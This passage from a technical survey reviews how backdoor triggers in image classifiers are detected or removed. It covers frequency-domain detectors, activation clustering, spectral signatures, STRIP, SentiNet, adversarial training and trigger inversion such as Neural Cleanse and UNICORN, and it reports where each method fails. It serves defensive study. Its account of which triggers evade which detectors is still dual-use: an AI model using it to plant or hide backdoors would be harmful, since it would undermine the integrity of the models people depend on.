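| Blended cartoon | 30.90 | 96.30 | 99.43 | 100 |
| Natural picture as a patch | 10.24 | 99.61 | 95.00 | 100 |
| Square computed from a network | 12.59 | 99.82 | 99.94 | 100 |
| Watermark | 72.19 | 99.99 | 100 | 100 |
| Faint change to the whole image | 56.46 | 99.99 | 100 | – |
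| Change to a few pixels | 0.00 | 100 | 99.94 | – |
| Clean images flagged by mistake | 1.9 | 2.3 | 12.1 | 1.4–1.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the pixel-based network was useless against BadNets because it flagged images with white squares less often than clean ones. The DCT can be reversed exactly, so it adds no information to the pixels. It probably helps because a sharp edge anywhere in an image affects the same group of high-frequency coefficients, while a network working from pixels has to find the edge and then distinguish it from edges that belong to the scene.

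Poisoned images were easier to detect when they were larger. For faces at 224 by 224 pixels, a linear classifier, which only computes a weighted sum of the coefficients, was enough. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier caught 28.41% of the white squares, and reaching 90.50% took six convolutional layers.

How useful the detector is depends on what the defender does with the flagged images. Suppose 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images contain the white square. The detector would flag about 450 of them, along with 1,100 clean ones. The defender could delete all the flagged images, because losing 2% of the clean data does little harm. The 50 or so remaining poisoned images would make up 0.1% of the set, and whether that is enough to plant the backdoor depends on the trigger and the model.

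Zeng, Park and colleagues say their detector needs no prior knowledge of the attack. It doesn't need the exact patterns, but random white rectangles are similar to the BadNets square, and random blends are similar to the cartoon blend. They didn't test the detector on colour filters or warps. A low-pass filter removes fine detail instead of adding it, so a detector would have to look for unusually little fine detail. Clean photographs with captions, logos or heavy sharpening also have unusually strong fine detail, so images collected from the web might cause more false alarms than these test sets did.

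### Unfamiliar data and contaminated samples

The detector was much less accurate when the images it checked were unlike the clean images it had learned from. Zeng, Park and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it on German traffic signs. It still flagged at least 96% of the images with each trigger, but its accuracy fell to about 68% because it also flagged 63% of the clean signs.

The researchers then tuned the detector on 100 clean traffic signs and 100 manipulated copies. This reduced false alarms to about 17% for most triggers, and detection of most triggers stayed at 96% or higher. But detection of the blended cartoon dropped from 96.18% to 45.67%. Zeng, Park and colleagues attribute this drop to the large difference between the two datasets.

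The problem did not recur on a set of Chinese traffic signs, where the tuned CIFAR-10 detector caught 92.01% of the blended images but also flagged about a quarter of the clean ones. A detector trained on public images can therefore help find suspicious examples in a new dataset, but deleting everything it flags would remove many clean images too.

Even a small sample of clean images from the right dataset can be hard to obtain, because a single poisoned image can make the detector fail. Zeng, Pan and colleagues trained the frequency detector with 100 CIFAR-10 images that were supposed to be clean. It detected 99.95% of the BadNets images when all 100 were clean, but only 3.11% when one was poisoned. The detector probably learned from that one image to treat the trigger's frequencies as normal. One poisoned image might do less damage in a larger sample.

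Human inspection wouldn't reliably prevent this. At the professional inspectors' error rates, inspection would reduce a set of 1,000 images, 100 of them dirty-label poisoned, to about 818 clean images and 11 poisoned ones. A random sample of 100 from these would contain at least one poisoned image almost three times out of four.

### Evidence since 2021

Zeng, Park and colleagues also found that smooth triggers, which avoid abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, leave much weaker evidence in the high frequencies. Training the detector on such triggers, however, restored much of its effectiveness.

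Rao, Wang and Liu (2024) later found, in *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain*, that visible triggers such as the BadNets patch change the low frequencies most, while faint ones such as the warp and ISSBA's hidden text act mainly on the middle and high frequencies. This is still compatible with the earlier detection results. A white square brightens a whole area, which adds strong low frequencies, but the photograph already has plenty of those. The patch adds less to the high frequencies, but the addition is more conspicuous because photographs normally have so little high-frequency content.

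Rao and colleagues also added fixed random noise to different frequencies. A strength of 0.06 was enough for a high attack success rate in the high frequencies, while the attack needed a strength of 0.8 in the low frequencies and still succeeded less often. A faint trigger is therefore easiest for a network to learn in the high frequencies, which is also where a detector has the best chance of finding it.

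By 2025, some attack designers, including Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues with 3S-Attack, required triggered images to have a normal-looking frequency spectrum. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) reports that a linear detector trained and tested on the same kind of trigger had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on clean and on triggered images) of 58.7% to 86.9%, where guessing gives 50%. It also reports that the detector transferred poorly to other triggers. These figures are far below those from 2021, but the choice of detector may explain part of the difference. Linear classifiers had also done badly on small images in 2021, and the 2026 paper cautions that a stronger detector might do better.

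Recent detectors of poisoned training images often rely on more than the pixels. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare nine of them, all of which use a model trained on the suspicious data.

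## Finding poisoned images from the model's response

A defender can train a model on suspicious data and then observe how it responds to each image. This often reveals more than inspecting the pixels, because training makes the model respond strongly even to a faint trigger.

An image may be poisoned if the network's internal values for it differ from those for other images with the same label, if the prediction stays the same when it should change, or if one small region determines the prediction. Each sign depends on an assumption about the trigger, so a method that works well on patches may miss filters or warps.

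### Two groups under one label

A stop sign with a sticker and a real speed-limit sign may both get the label "speed limit", but for different reasons. The network recognises the digits on one and the sticker on the other. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for this difference in the network's activations, the values that its neurons compute:

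1. The defender trains a network on the suspicious data.
2. For every training image, the defender records the activations of the last hidden layer, from which the network computes its scores.
3. The defender takes all images with one label and compresses the activations of each to ten numbers.
4. An algorithm called k-means divides these images into two groups, so that each image is closer to the average of its own group than to that of the other.
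5. The defender decides whether one of the groups is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two groups even if the class is clean. The relative size of the groups is one clue. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while classes with 15% poisoned images split 85 to 15. Size is useless as a clue when the attacker poisons about a third of the class.

A more reliable test is to train a new network without one of the groups and use it to classify the images in that group. In an experiment on handwritten digits labelled as zeros, the new network classified 96% of a clean group as zeros. It classified only 1% of a poisoned group as zeros and 90% as nines, which is what those images showed.

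Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested the method on images with patch triggers. With 10% of each class of digits poisoned, it sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs with a patch resembling a Post-it note, at poisoning rates of 15% and 33%. The researchers couldn't plant a backdoor in the traffic-sign network with 10% or less of the target class poisoned, so the traffic-sign results don't cover rates that low.

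The wrong labels probably contributed to this success. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues found that the activations of poisoned digits lay close to those of clean digits from their original class. Most of the network still processes a four labelled as a seven much like any other four. In clean-label poisoning, where the labels are correct, the trigger alone would have to separate the poisoned images from the clean ones.

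Subtle triggers can also make poisoned images harder to find. Guo and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, the model's internal values for poisoned and clean images don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel.

### The direction in which a class varies most

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also compare the internal values of images with the same label, but give each image a score instead of dividing the class into groups. Let R(xᵢ) be the list of internal values for image i, and R̄ the average over the class. The defender subtracts R̄ from every R(xᵢ), puts the results into a matrix with one row per image, and computes its top singular vector v. This is the direction, of length 1, in which the images vary most. The outlier score is the squared projection onto it:

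τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times as many images from each class as they think the attacker could have poisoned.

The method works only if v points towards the poisoned images. Suppose that these make up a share ε of the class and that their average lies at a distance Δ from the average of the clean images. If each group has a variance of σ² along the line between the two averages, the variance of the whole class along that line is

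σ² + ε(1 − ε)Δ²

For example, if σ² is 1, Δ is 8 and ε is 10%, the variance is 1 + 0.09 × 64 = 6.76. The clean images may also vary in other ways, such as whether the bird is flying or sitting. If the variance in that direction is 4, which is less than 6.76, v still points towards the poisoned images. Their average score is about 53, compared with 1.6 for the clean ones.

If the attacker poisons only 1% of the class and nothing else changes, the variance along the line drops to 1.63. The direction of greatest variation then separates flying birds from sitting birds, so the scores don't help find the trigger.

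Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is now an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. This guarantee therefore requires the averages to be at least 7.7 standard deviations apart when 10% of the class is poisoned, and 24.5 when 1% is. The method can also work with less separation. Attacks can succeed at low poisoning rates. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which studies the method on models of program code, reports attack success rates of 100% even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

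The experiments on CIFAR-10 used single pixels and small X and L shapes as triggers. The table shows results for two single-pixel triggers that the researchers chose by hand to look like part of the scene.

| Trigger and target label | Poisoned images added | Attack success before removal | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey pixel on planes, "bird" | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% |
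| Grey pixel on planes, "bird" | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% |
| Brown pixel on cars, "cat" | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% |
| Brown pixel on cars, "cat" | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% |

Adding more poisoned images made them easier to find, as the formula predicts. The 57 images left in the first test were too few to keep the backdoor working, since an unpoisoned network also classified 1.2% of the planes with a grey pixel as birds. These results show that a single pixel can leave a clear trace inside a network, even if clustering doesn't find it. When Tran and colleagues tried the same calculation on the raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

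The defender usually doesn't know which class the attacker has targeted, so they have to remove images from all of them. If the defender expects at most 250 poisoned images, the method removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of these are clean, which is about 7% of CIFAR-10 and may be an acceptable loss.

Other researchers have had less success with the method. It missed most of the poisoned photographs in Wenger and colleagues' test, where the triggers were objects that people wore. Saha and colleagues report that, for most pairs of classes, it found none of their correctly labelled poisoned images, even when they specified which class was poisoned.

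### Predictions that survive mixing

Both of these methods require the training images. A defender who has only the finished model can still check each new input. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) mixes the input with other pictures and examines the model's predictions. The model should have low confidence when it classifies a photograph of a bird mixed with one of a truck. But if the bird photograph contains a trigger that works on any image, the mixture contains it too, and the model should still confidently return the target label.

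The defender mixes the input with N randomly chosen clean images and measures the model's uncertainty about each mixture by its entropy:

Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the probability the model gives label i. The entropy is 0 if one label has probability 1 and highest if all labels are equally likely. The final measure is the average of Hₙ over all N mixtures.

The following example has three labels (bird, truck and ship) and three mixtures. The target label is "ship", and all the numbers are invented.

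| Input | Probabilities, first mixture | Second mixture | Third mixture | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean bird | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 1.23 |
| Bird with trigger | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.005, 0.005, 0.99 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | 0.18 |

For the first mixture of the clean bird, the three terms are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.46, giving an entropy of about 1.49. The other two mixtures have entropies of 1.30 and 0.92, so the average is 1.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the defender would accept the clean bird and reject the one with the trigger.

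The formula averages the entropy of the model's prediction for each mixture and doesn't compare the labels of different mixtures, although Gao, Xu and colleagues describe the measure as the randomness of the predicted labels. If the model gave three mixtures of a clean image three different labels, each with a probability of 0.99, the average entropy would be only about 0.09, and the defender would reject the image. The method therefore also relies on mixing to make the model unsure about clean images.

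The defender can set the threshold without any triggered images by measuring the entropy of many clean images and fitting a normal distribution to the values. On CIFAR-10 with a small trigger, the clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so a threshold of 0.28 should reject about 1% of them.

The table shows the percentage of triggered images that the method failed to detect. The threshold is set to reject 1% of clean images in all but the last two rows.

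| Trigger | Images | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Square of nine pixels | Handwritten digits | 1.85% |
| Heart as large as the image | Handwritten digits | 0% |
| Small opaque pattern | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Large opaque pattern | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Small opaque pattern | German traffic signs | 0% |
| Small pattern, 90% transparent | CIFAR-10 | 0.10% |
| Hello Kitty blend, 70% transparent | CIFAR-10 | 0% |

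The threshold for the 90% transparent pattern was set to reject 0.5% of clean images. For the Hello Kitty blend, every triggered image had lower entropy than any clean one, so a suitable threshold would separate them without error. According to the paper's text, rejecting 1% of clean images always kept the share of missed triggered images below 1%, but the square is an exception.

The size of the trigger matters little because mixing preserves the pattern wherever it is, but mixing also makes the pattern fainter. If the defender gives both pictures equal weight, a cartoon with a blend ratio of 0.3 drops to 0.15, and the network must still respond to it for detection to work. Chen, Liu and colleagues' face-recognition networks often responded less reliably to weaker blends, so a blend that barely works before mixing might escape detection.

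Mixing may also destroy triggers that depend on the rest of the image. An exclusive trigger, which works only on the image it was computed for, should stop working once the defender adds another picture. Adding a sharp photograph to a low-pass filtered one puts fine detail back, so a backdoor that responds to missing detail might not activate. Gao, Xu and colleagues didn't test these triggers.

The researchers tested a source-specific backdoor, in which the trigger was meant to work on only seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It succeeded 98.2% of the time on those classes, but only 19.7% of the time on ships and 12.4% on trucks. The entropies of triggered and clean images still differed, but not clearly enough to set a threshold from clean images alone. They therefore list source-specific triggers as a weakness of the method.

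Checking an input takes little time. On traffic signs, ten mixtures were enough, and checking them added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that normally took 4.6 milliseconds.

### A region that changes other images

In *SentiNet*, Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) also copy parts of the input onto clean images, but they first try to find the trigger using a saliency map, which shows how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction. They make the map with Grad-CAM, which uses the network's final layers to measure how strongly each region supports a label.

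The map often highlights the real object as well as the trigger. To separate them, the defender divides the image into segments, classifies each one with the network, and makes maps for the most likely alternative labels. Subtracting these from the original map removes regions that support other labels, such as the stop sign around a sticker, and leaves the suspected trigger.

The defender then pastes this region onto 100 clean images and counts how many get the suspicious label. A trigger should change most of them, but a large piece of an ordinary object might too, because it covers what was in the picture. To check for this, the defender fills the same region with random noise and measures how confident the network remains. If it is still confident, the region didn't cover too much, and its content must have changed the labels. The defender learns the normal range of both measurements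 from clean images and flags inputs outside it.

The tests covered two networks with backdoors and one ordinary network. The ordinary network has no trigger, but an adversarial patch, which is a sticker computed to mislead the network, has a similar effect.

| Attack | Attacks detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Square trigger on faces, planted by changing the network's weights | 99.2% | 0.3% |
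| Flower on stop signs, planted by data poisoning | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial patch, inserted digitally | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Printed adversarial patch, filmed beside a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |

Data poisoning produced the weakest result. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the traffic-sign network, which came from *BadNets*. Its saliency maps were coarser than those of the other networks, so the cut-out regions probably included parts of the sign. The experiment was also small, with 134 successful attacks.

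This method works only if the trigger is local, so it is unlikely to detect filters, warps or blends that cover the whole image. For example, if the saliency map covers only the bird in a sepia photograph, pasting the bird onto another picture leaves the rest of that picture in its normal colours. If the map covers the entire photograph, pasting it replaces the other picture completely, and the noise test doesn't help because the noise would replace the whole picture too.

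Chou and colleagues found the same difficulty with large patches. A partly transparent patch that covered more than about 35% of the image could escape detection and still succeed about 90% of the time. They also expect problems with triggers made of separate pieces and with patches that work on only one image.

The defender can also repair an input by covering the suspected trigger. SentiNet and Februus both use saliency maps and assume that the trigger is local. SentiNet is also slow, taking about 2.5 seconds per image, which Chou and colleagues consider acceptable for face recognition but possibly too slow for a self-driving car.

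### Looking for pixels that hardly vary

Aseervatham and colleagues designed their variance-based defence for patches and blends in training data. It relies on the fact that a fixed trigger makes the affected pixels more alike from one image to the next. If a pixel x has a variance of Var(x) in clean photographs, blending in a key value at a ratio of α changes this to

(1 − α)² Var(x)

An opaque patch reduces the variance to zero. A blend ratio of 0.5 leaves 25% of it, but a ratio of 0.1 leaves 81%.

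To use this, the defender first has to find some images that are probably poisoned. Aseervatham and colleagues train a very simple network with only one or two convolutional layers. It is too simple to recognise ordinary objects well, but it can learn a small fixed pattern. The images that it classifies most confidently are therefore likely to contain a trigger. The defence then works as follows:

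1. For each label, the defender takes the 20 images that the simple network classifies correctly with the highest confidence.
2. The defender finds the pixel that most influences the predictions for these images, and checks whether it is about as influential in the images with the lowest confidence. If it is, the class is probably clean.
3. For each suspicious class, the defender selects the pixels that influence the prediction strongly and also vary little across the 20 images. The average colours of these pixels form the suspected trigger.
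4. The defender stamps this pattern on images from other classes and keeps it only if it often changes their predicted label.
5. The defender trains a small detector for each remaining pattern, using clean images and copies with the pattern at random blend ratios, and runs it on the whole training set.

The defender also gets a picture of the suspected trigger, so a person can judge whether it looks like one. Steps 1 to 3 would probably fail if the trigger moved from image to image. Step 3 would also be less useful if the trigger covered every pixel equally. Such a trigger would lower the variance by the same factor everywhere, and rescaling the variances to run from 0 to 1 cancels that factor.

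Aseervatham and colleagues ran their tests in BackdoorBench, a public framework for comparing backdoor attacks and defences. Their triggers were four small squares and grids, a small Hello Kitty, and a Hello Kitty that spans the whole image. The table gives F₁ scores in percent. F₁ combines the share of flagged images that are poisoned with the share of poisoned images that the method flags, and it is high only if both are. For the last two columns, the attacker poisoned every class and used only the squares and grids.

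| Blend ratio | CIFAR-10, one target label | Tiny ImageNet, one target label | CIFAR-10, every class | Tiny ImageNet, every class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.3 | 83.1 | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 | 72.1 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 91.7 | 42.6 |
| 1 (opaque) | 99.3 | 99.0 | 93.6 | 66.5 |

The scores for a single target label are less impressive than they look. The researchers always poisoned 10% of the training set. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 500 images, so about 10,000 poisoned images got a label that normally belongs to 500. A defender who flagged every image with that label would have an F₁ score of about 98%. On CIFAR-10, the same approach would score roughly 70%, and the method clearly improves on that.

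When the attacker poisons every class, only about a tenth of each class is poisoned, and flagging every image would give a score of 18%. The columns for this setting are a better guide to attacks that poison a small part of a class. In them, the method works fairly well on strong triggers but poorly on faint ones, especially on Tiny ImageNet, where each class contains only about 50 poisoned images.

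In the same experiments, a different research group tested clustering. SCAn, one of the competing methods, uses a statistical model to sort internal values into two groups. With one target label, it scored 100% on CIFAR-10 and 94.4% on Tiny ImageNet for the large, opaque Hello Kitty trigger, so large triggers can also stand out inside a network. For faint blends at a ratio of 0.1, SCAn averaged 92.8% and 75.8%, slightly below the variance-based defence. It failed almost completely when the attacker poisoned every class.

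AGPD did better than the variance-based defence on faint blends in every class, scoring 70.7% on CIFAR-10 and 20.8% on Tiny ImageNet at a ratio of 0.1. Over all 80 experiments, the variance-based defence averaged 78.7%, AGPD 70.8% and SCAn 55.4%. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which looks for images with unusually low training loss, averaged 62.5%. Aseervatham and colleagues left the competing methods at their default settings, which may have put them at a disadvantage, but SCAn and AGPD each received ten clean images per class that the variance-based defence didn't need.

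### Adversarial training against patches and blends

Instead of finding the poisoned images, a defender can try to keep the network from learning their trigger. Adversarial training changes every training image slightly, in whichever way makes the network perform worst, and trains the network to give the original label anyway. It minimises

Σ max ℓ(f(x′ᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the loss, f is the network, and the maximum covers every permitted change x′ᵢ of image xᵢ.

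Earlier research found that adversarial training could make backdoors stronger. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows that the effect depends on which changes the defender permits and on whether the trigger is a patch or covers the whole image.

Changing each pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255 cut the attack success rate of a Hello Kitty blend on CIFAR-10 from 98.5% to 4.6%. Against a checkerboard patch of 3 by 3 pixels, the rate was still 100% with a limit of 12 levels. It came close to zero only at 16 levels, when clean accuracy had dropped to about 70%. A change of 12 levels barely alters a black-and-white checkerboard, whereas a faint blend may not differ from the clean image by much more than that.

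Spatial changes, which move pixels slightly instead of changing their values, had the opposite effect. They reduced the patch's success rate from 100% to 3.0%, but the blend still succeeded about 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that moving pixels easily distorts a small patch. A cartoon spread over the whole image probably remains recognisable after the same shifts. Either type of change easily defeated the warp from WaNet.

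Moving pixels at random was much less effective against the patch than choosing the worst shifts. At a clean accuracy of about 84%, the patch still succeeded 45.0% of the time with random shifts, compared with 3.0% with the worst ones.

Gao, Wu and colleagues combined both types of change to protect against both kinds of trigger. The table compares the combination on CIFAR-10 with ABL, which also tries to make the network forget the images it identifies. The last three columns give attack success rates in percent.

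| Trigger | Poisoning rate | No defence | ABL | Combined adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch, 3 by 3 pixels | 1% | 100 | 94.3 | 2.6 |
| Patches in four corners, correct labels | 1% | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Hello Kitty blend | 5% | 98.5 | 47.7 | 3.7 |
| Noise blend | 5% | 100 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 5% | 95.0 | 98.6 | 1.8 |

ABL either removed a backdoor almost completely or hardly affected it, except for the Hello Kitty blend. It failed on the checkerboard at a poisoning rate of 1%, so its much better detection scores at 10% in Aseervatham and colleagues' tests may not hold at lower rates. However, the two studies measured different things and used different patches.

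Combined adversarial training was more consistent, but it cut average accuracy on clean images from 94.4% to 81.6%, more than tripling the error rate. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%, and the noise-blend attack still succeeded 22.9% of the time. Gao, Wu and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy the method's main limitation.

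## Reconstructing the trigger from a trained model

Many developers use models that somebody else trained, so they never see the poisoned images. They can still test the model by trigger inversion, which means searching for a small change to clean images that makes the model give nearly all of them the same label. If they find such a change, it may be the trigger or close to it.

Searching for the trigger requires the model and a few clean, correctly labeled images. It also requires an assumption about the injection function, because an image can be changed in too many ways to search them all.

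### The search in Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, the best-known form of trigger inversion, dates from 2019. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, describe a backdoor as a shortcut between classes. In an ordinary network, it takes a large change to make cats, trucks and ships all come out as birds. In a network with a backdoor for "bird", adding the trigger is enough, whatever the image shows. If δ(i) is the smallest change that sends images of all other classes to label i, T is the trigger and t is its target label, then

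δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other label i

The first inequality always holds if the trigger works on every image. The second is an assumption, which is reasonable if the attacker has kept the trigger small to avoid notice. The method has four steps:

1. The defender picks a label t and treats it as a possible target.
2. The defender searches for a mask m and a pattern k that send clean images of all other classes to t, while keeping the mask as small as possible.
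3. The defender repeats the search for every label.
4. The defender compares the sizes of the masks and flags any label whose mask is abnormally small.

The search uses the formula for a patch, x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ k, and minimises

Σ ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ|m|

The first term is the loss of the network f on the triggered images, with t as their label. The second term penalises large masks, and λ sets its weight. The mask's values range from 0 to 1, and |m| is the sum of those values, so a mask that completely replaces nine pixels has a size of 9. The optimisation adjusts the mask and the pattern but keeps the network's parameters fixed.

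Without the penalty on mask size, the search could cover every image with a photograph of a bird, which a clean network would also label "bird". Finding a mask is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if the mask is small.

The search finds the smallest pattern that works, so the result may be smaller than the attacker's trigger and look somewhat different. Wang, Yao and colleagues also considered simply checking for a label that appears too often among the model's ordinary mistakes, but this consistently failed to detect the backdoor in one of their traffic-sign models.

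### An outlier among ten labels

Suppose that a defender runs the search on a CIFAR-10 model and gets these invented mask sizes:

| Label | Mask size | Distance from the median |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | 92 | 6 |
| Car | 105 | 7 |
| Bird | 14 | 84 |
| Cat | 88 | 10 |
| Deer | 110 | 12 |
| Dog | 97 | 1 |
| Frog | 101 | 3 |
| Horse | 94 | 4 |
| Ship | 108 | 10 |
| Truck | 99 | 1 |

A common outlier test uses medians because one extreme value hardly affects them. The median mask size is 98, and the median of the distances in the last column is 6.5. Multiplying 6.5 by 1.4826 gives 9.6, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The mask for "bird" is 84 below the median, or about 8.7 of these units. The next smallest mask, for "cat", is only 1.0 unit below. With a cut-off of 2, the defender flags only "bird".

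This works only if most labels are clean, as Wang, Yao and colleagues assume. If seven of the ten labels had backdoors with masks of about 14, the median would also be about 14 and none of the seven would look unusually small. Salem and colleagues planted a backdoor for every label, and Neural Cleanse classified their models as clean.

### Why the search suits patches

A patch trigger has exactly the form that the search assumes. If the attacker used a 3-by-3-pixel square, that square is a solution with a mask size of 9.

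A blended trigger has the same form, but its mask is not small. Blending a cartoon into a CIFAR-10 image at a ratio of 0.1 gives each of the 1,024 pixels a mask value of 0.1, for a total of about 102, which would not stand out in the table above. Neural Cleanse still detects many blended triggers, probably because a few pixels of the cartoon at full strength can activate the backdoor.

Some simple filters also fit the formula, but most don't. Darkening an image by 10%, for example, is equivalent to a blend, again with a mask size of about 102. But the formula multiplies each pixel's original value by 1 − m, which is never above 1, so it can't reproduce a filter that increases contrast. It also treats red, green and blue separately, whereas a black-and-white filter has to combine them.

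A warp is even further from the assumed form. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 in two photographs, but the pixel beside it is 200 in one and 20 in the other. Shifting the image by half a pixel turns the 100 into 150 in the first and 60 in the second. The formula gives the same result for both because it uses only the 100 and the fixed values of m and k. Input-dependent triggers cause a similar problem, since no single pattern k can reproduce them.

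### Stimulating single neurons

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), the method for which Liu, Lee and colleagues first created filter triggers, starts from individual neurons instead. The defender runs clean images through the network and changes the activation of one neuron at a time. If raising a neuron's activation sends many different images to the same label, that neuron may have learned to detect a trigger. The defender then searches for a change to the input that activates the neuron, and checks whether this change also sends other images to that label. The change can be a filter as well as a patch, because the neuron's response doesn't depend on how many pixels the trigger alters.

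In a hypothetical example, a network gives a photograph of a cat a score of 9 for "cat" and 2 for "bird". One neuron, inactive on this photograph, adds 0.8 to the "bird" score for each unit of activation. Raising its activation to 10 increases the "bird" score to 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10, so the network now returns "bird".

Suppose the backdoor uses four neurons, and each adds 0.2 per unit. The trigger raises all four to 10, and the score for "bird" is again 10. But if the defender raises only one to 10, the score is 4 and the network still returns "cat". Testing the neurons one by one would miss this backdoor unless the defender raised one of them far beyond its normal range.

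Popovic and colleagues criticize ABS for assuming that a small subset of neurons has learned the trigger. They report that this assumption failed on models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition at the NeurIPS 2022 conference. Testing combinations of neurons instead of single ones quickly becomes impractical, because a layer of 512 neurons contains about 2.8 billion groups of four.

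### Searching in other spaces than pixels

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, keep the mask and the pattern but apply them after converting the image into a different description:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ k)

The function φ converts the pixels, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back. If φ leaves the pixels unchanged, the formula is the same as the one in Neural Cleanse.

A black-and-white filter shows the advantage. Let φ describe each pixel by the average of its three colour values, followed by how much red and green each differ from that average. The filter then sets the last two numbers to 0.

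| Step | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Original red, green, blue | 200, 100, 60 | 50, 100, 150 |
| After φ | 120, 80, −20 | 100, −50, 0 |
| After mask and pattern | 120, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |
| After φ⁻¹ | 120, 120, 120 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Residual | −80, +20, +60 | +50, 0, −50 |

The residuals differ, but the mask and pattern are the same for both pixels. A trigger that changes pixel values differently in each image can therefore be a fixed pattern when described another way.

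The defender doesn't know which φ the attacker's trigger calls for. UNICORN therefore trains two neural networks, one for φ and one for its inverse, while it searches for the mask and pattern. Four constraints limit the search:

- Converting an image and converting it back must almost restore the original.
- The mask can cover at most 10% of the converted image.
- The triggered image must have a structural similarity to the original of more than 0.85.
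- A small share of the network's internal values, 10% by default, must be enough to produce the target label.

In the black-and-white example, the mask covers two-thirds of the values, so UNICORN would have to find a smaller change with a similar effect on the network.

To check the last constraint, the method combines the selected internal values from a triggered image with all the other values from a different, clean image. If the network still returns the target label, the selected values control the result whatever else the image contains. This assumption is looser than that of ABS because the backdoor can depend on many neurons. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested the idea on a network with a known patch trigger and got the target label 95.32% of the time.

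In tests on one network design with eight kinds of trigger, the reconstructed triggers had an average success rate of 94.25% with the constraint and 64.56% without it. Without the constraint, a flexible search can produce a general disturbance that has little to do with the backdoor.

To test detection, Wang, Mei and colleagues trained 20 clean CIFAR-10 models and 20 backdoored ones for each of three triggers. UNICORN classifies a model as backdoored if the reconstructed trigger for any label succeeds more than 90% of the time. The other four methods, including K-Arm, TABOR and a method by Hu and co-workers, search for a fixed pattern in the pixels. The table shows how many of the 20 models each method flagged.

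| Method | Patch | 1977 colour filter | Warp (WaNet) | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 19 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| K-Arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| TABOR | 20 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Hu and co-workers | 18 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| UNICORN | 19 | 20 | 18 | 1 |

All five methods detected patches well, but only UNICORN also detected most of the filters and warps. It had no more false alarms than Neural Cleanse, but only 20 clean models were tested, and one false alarm in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%.

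The quality of the reconstructed triggers follows the same pattern. On the same kind of network, the triggers Neural Cleanse reconstructed succeeded 90% to 92% of the time for patches, blends and sinusoids, but 56% to 74% of the time for colour filters, warps and BppAttack's colour quantisation. The triggers UNICORN reconstructed succeeded at least 94% of the time in every case.

UNICORN was less consistent on other networks. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested 88 combinations of network, dataset and trigger, and in five of them the reconstructed trigger succeeded less than 90% of the time. UNICORN would probably have missed those backdoors under its own threshold. It also takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse but needs only ten clean images per class.

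### Trying known kinds of trigger

Neural Cleanse, ABS and UNICORN need access to the network's internals. A developer who buys a model as a sealed program or an online service can only submit images and read the outputs. DeBackdoor, by Popovic and colleagues, works under these conditions. The defender chooses a template for each kind of trigger, and the method searches for the settings that work best, such as the position, size and pattern of a patch or the shifts at a warp's control points.

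The method can't compute which adjustment would improve a trigger, so it searches by trial and error. Simulated annealing starts with a random trigger, changes it slightly and keeps the change if the trigger works better. Early in the search, it also often keeps changes that make the trigger worse, which helps it move past triggers that no small change would improve. It does this less often as the search continues.

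The attack success rate is a poor guide for such small steps, because it changes only when the label of an image changes. Popovic and colleagues replace it with a smooth version:

average of 1 / (1 + e^(−λd))

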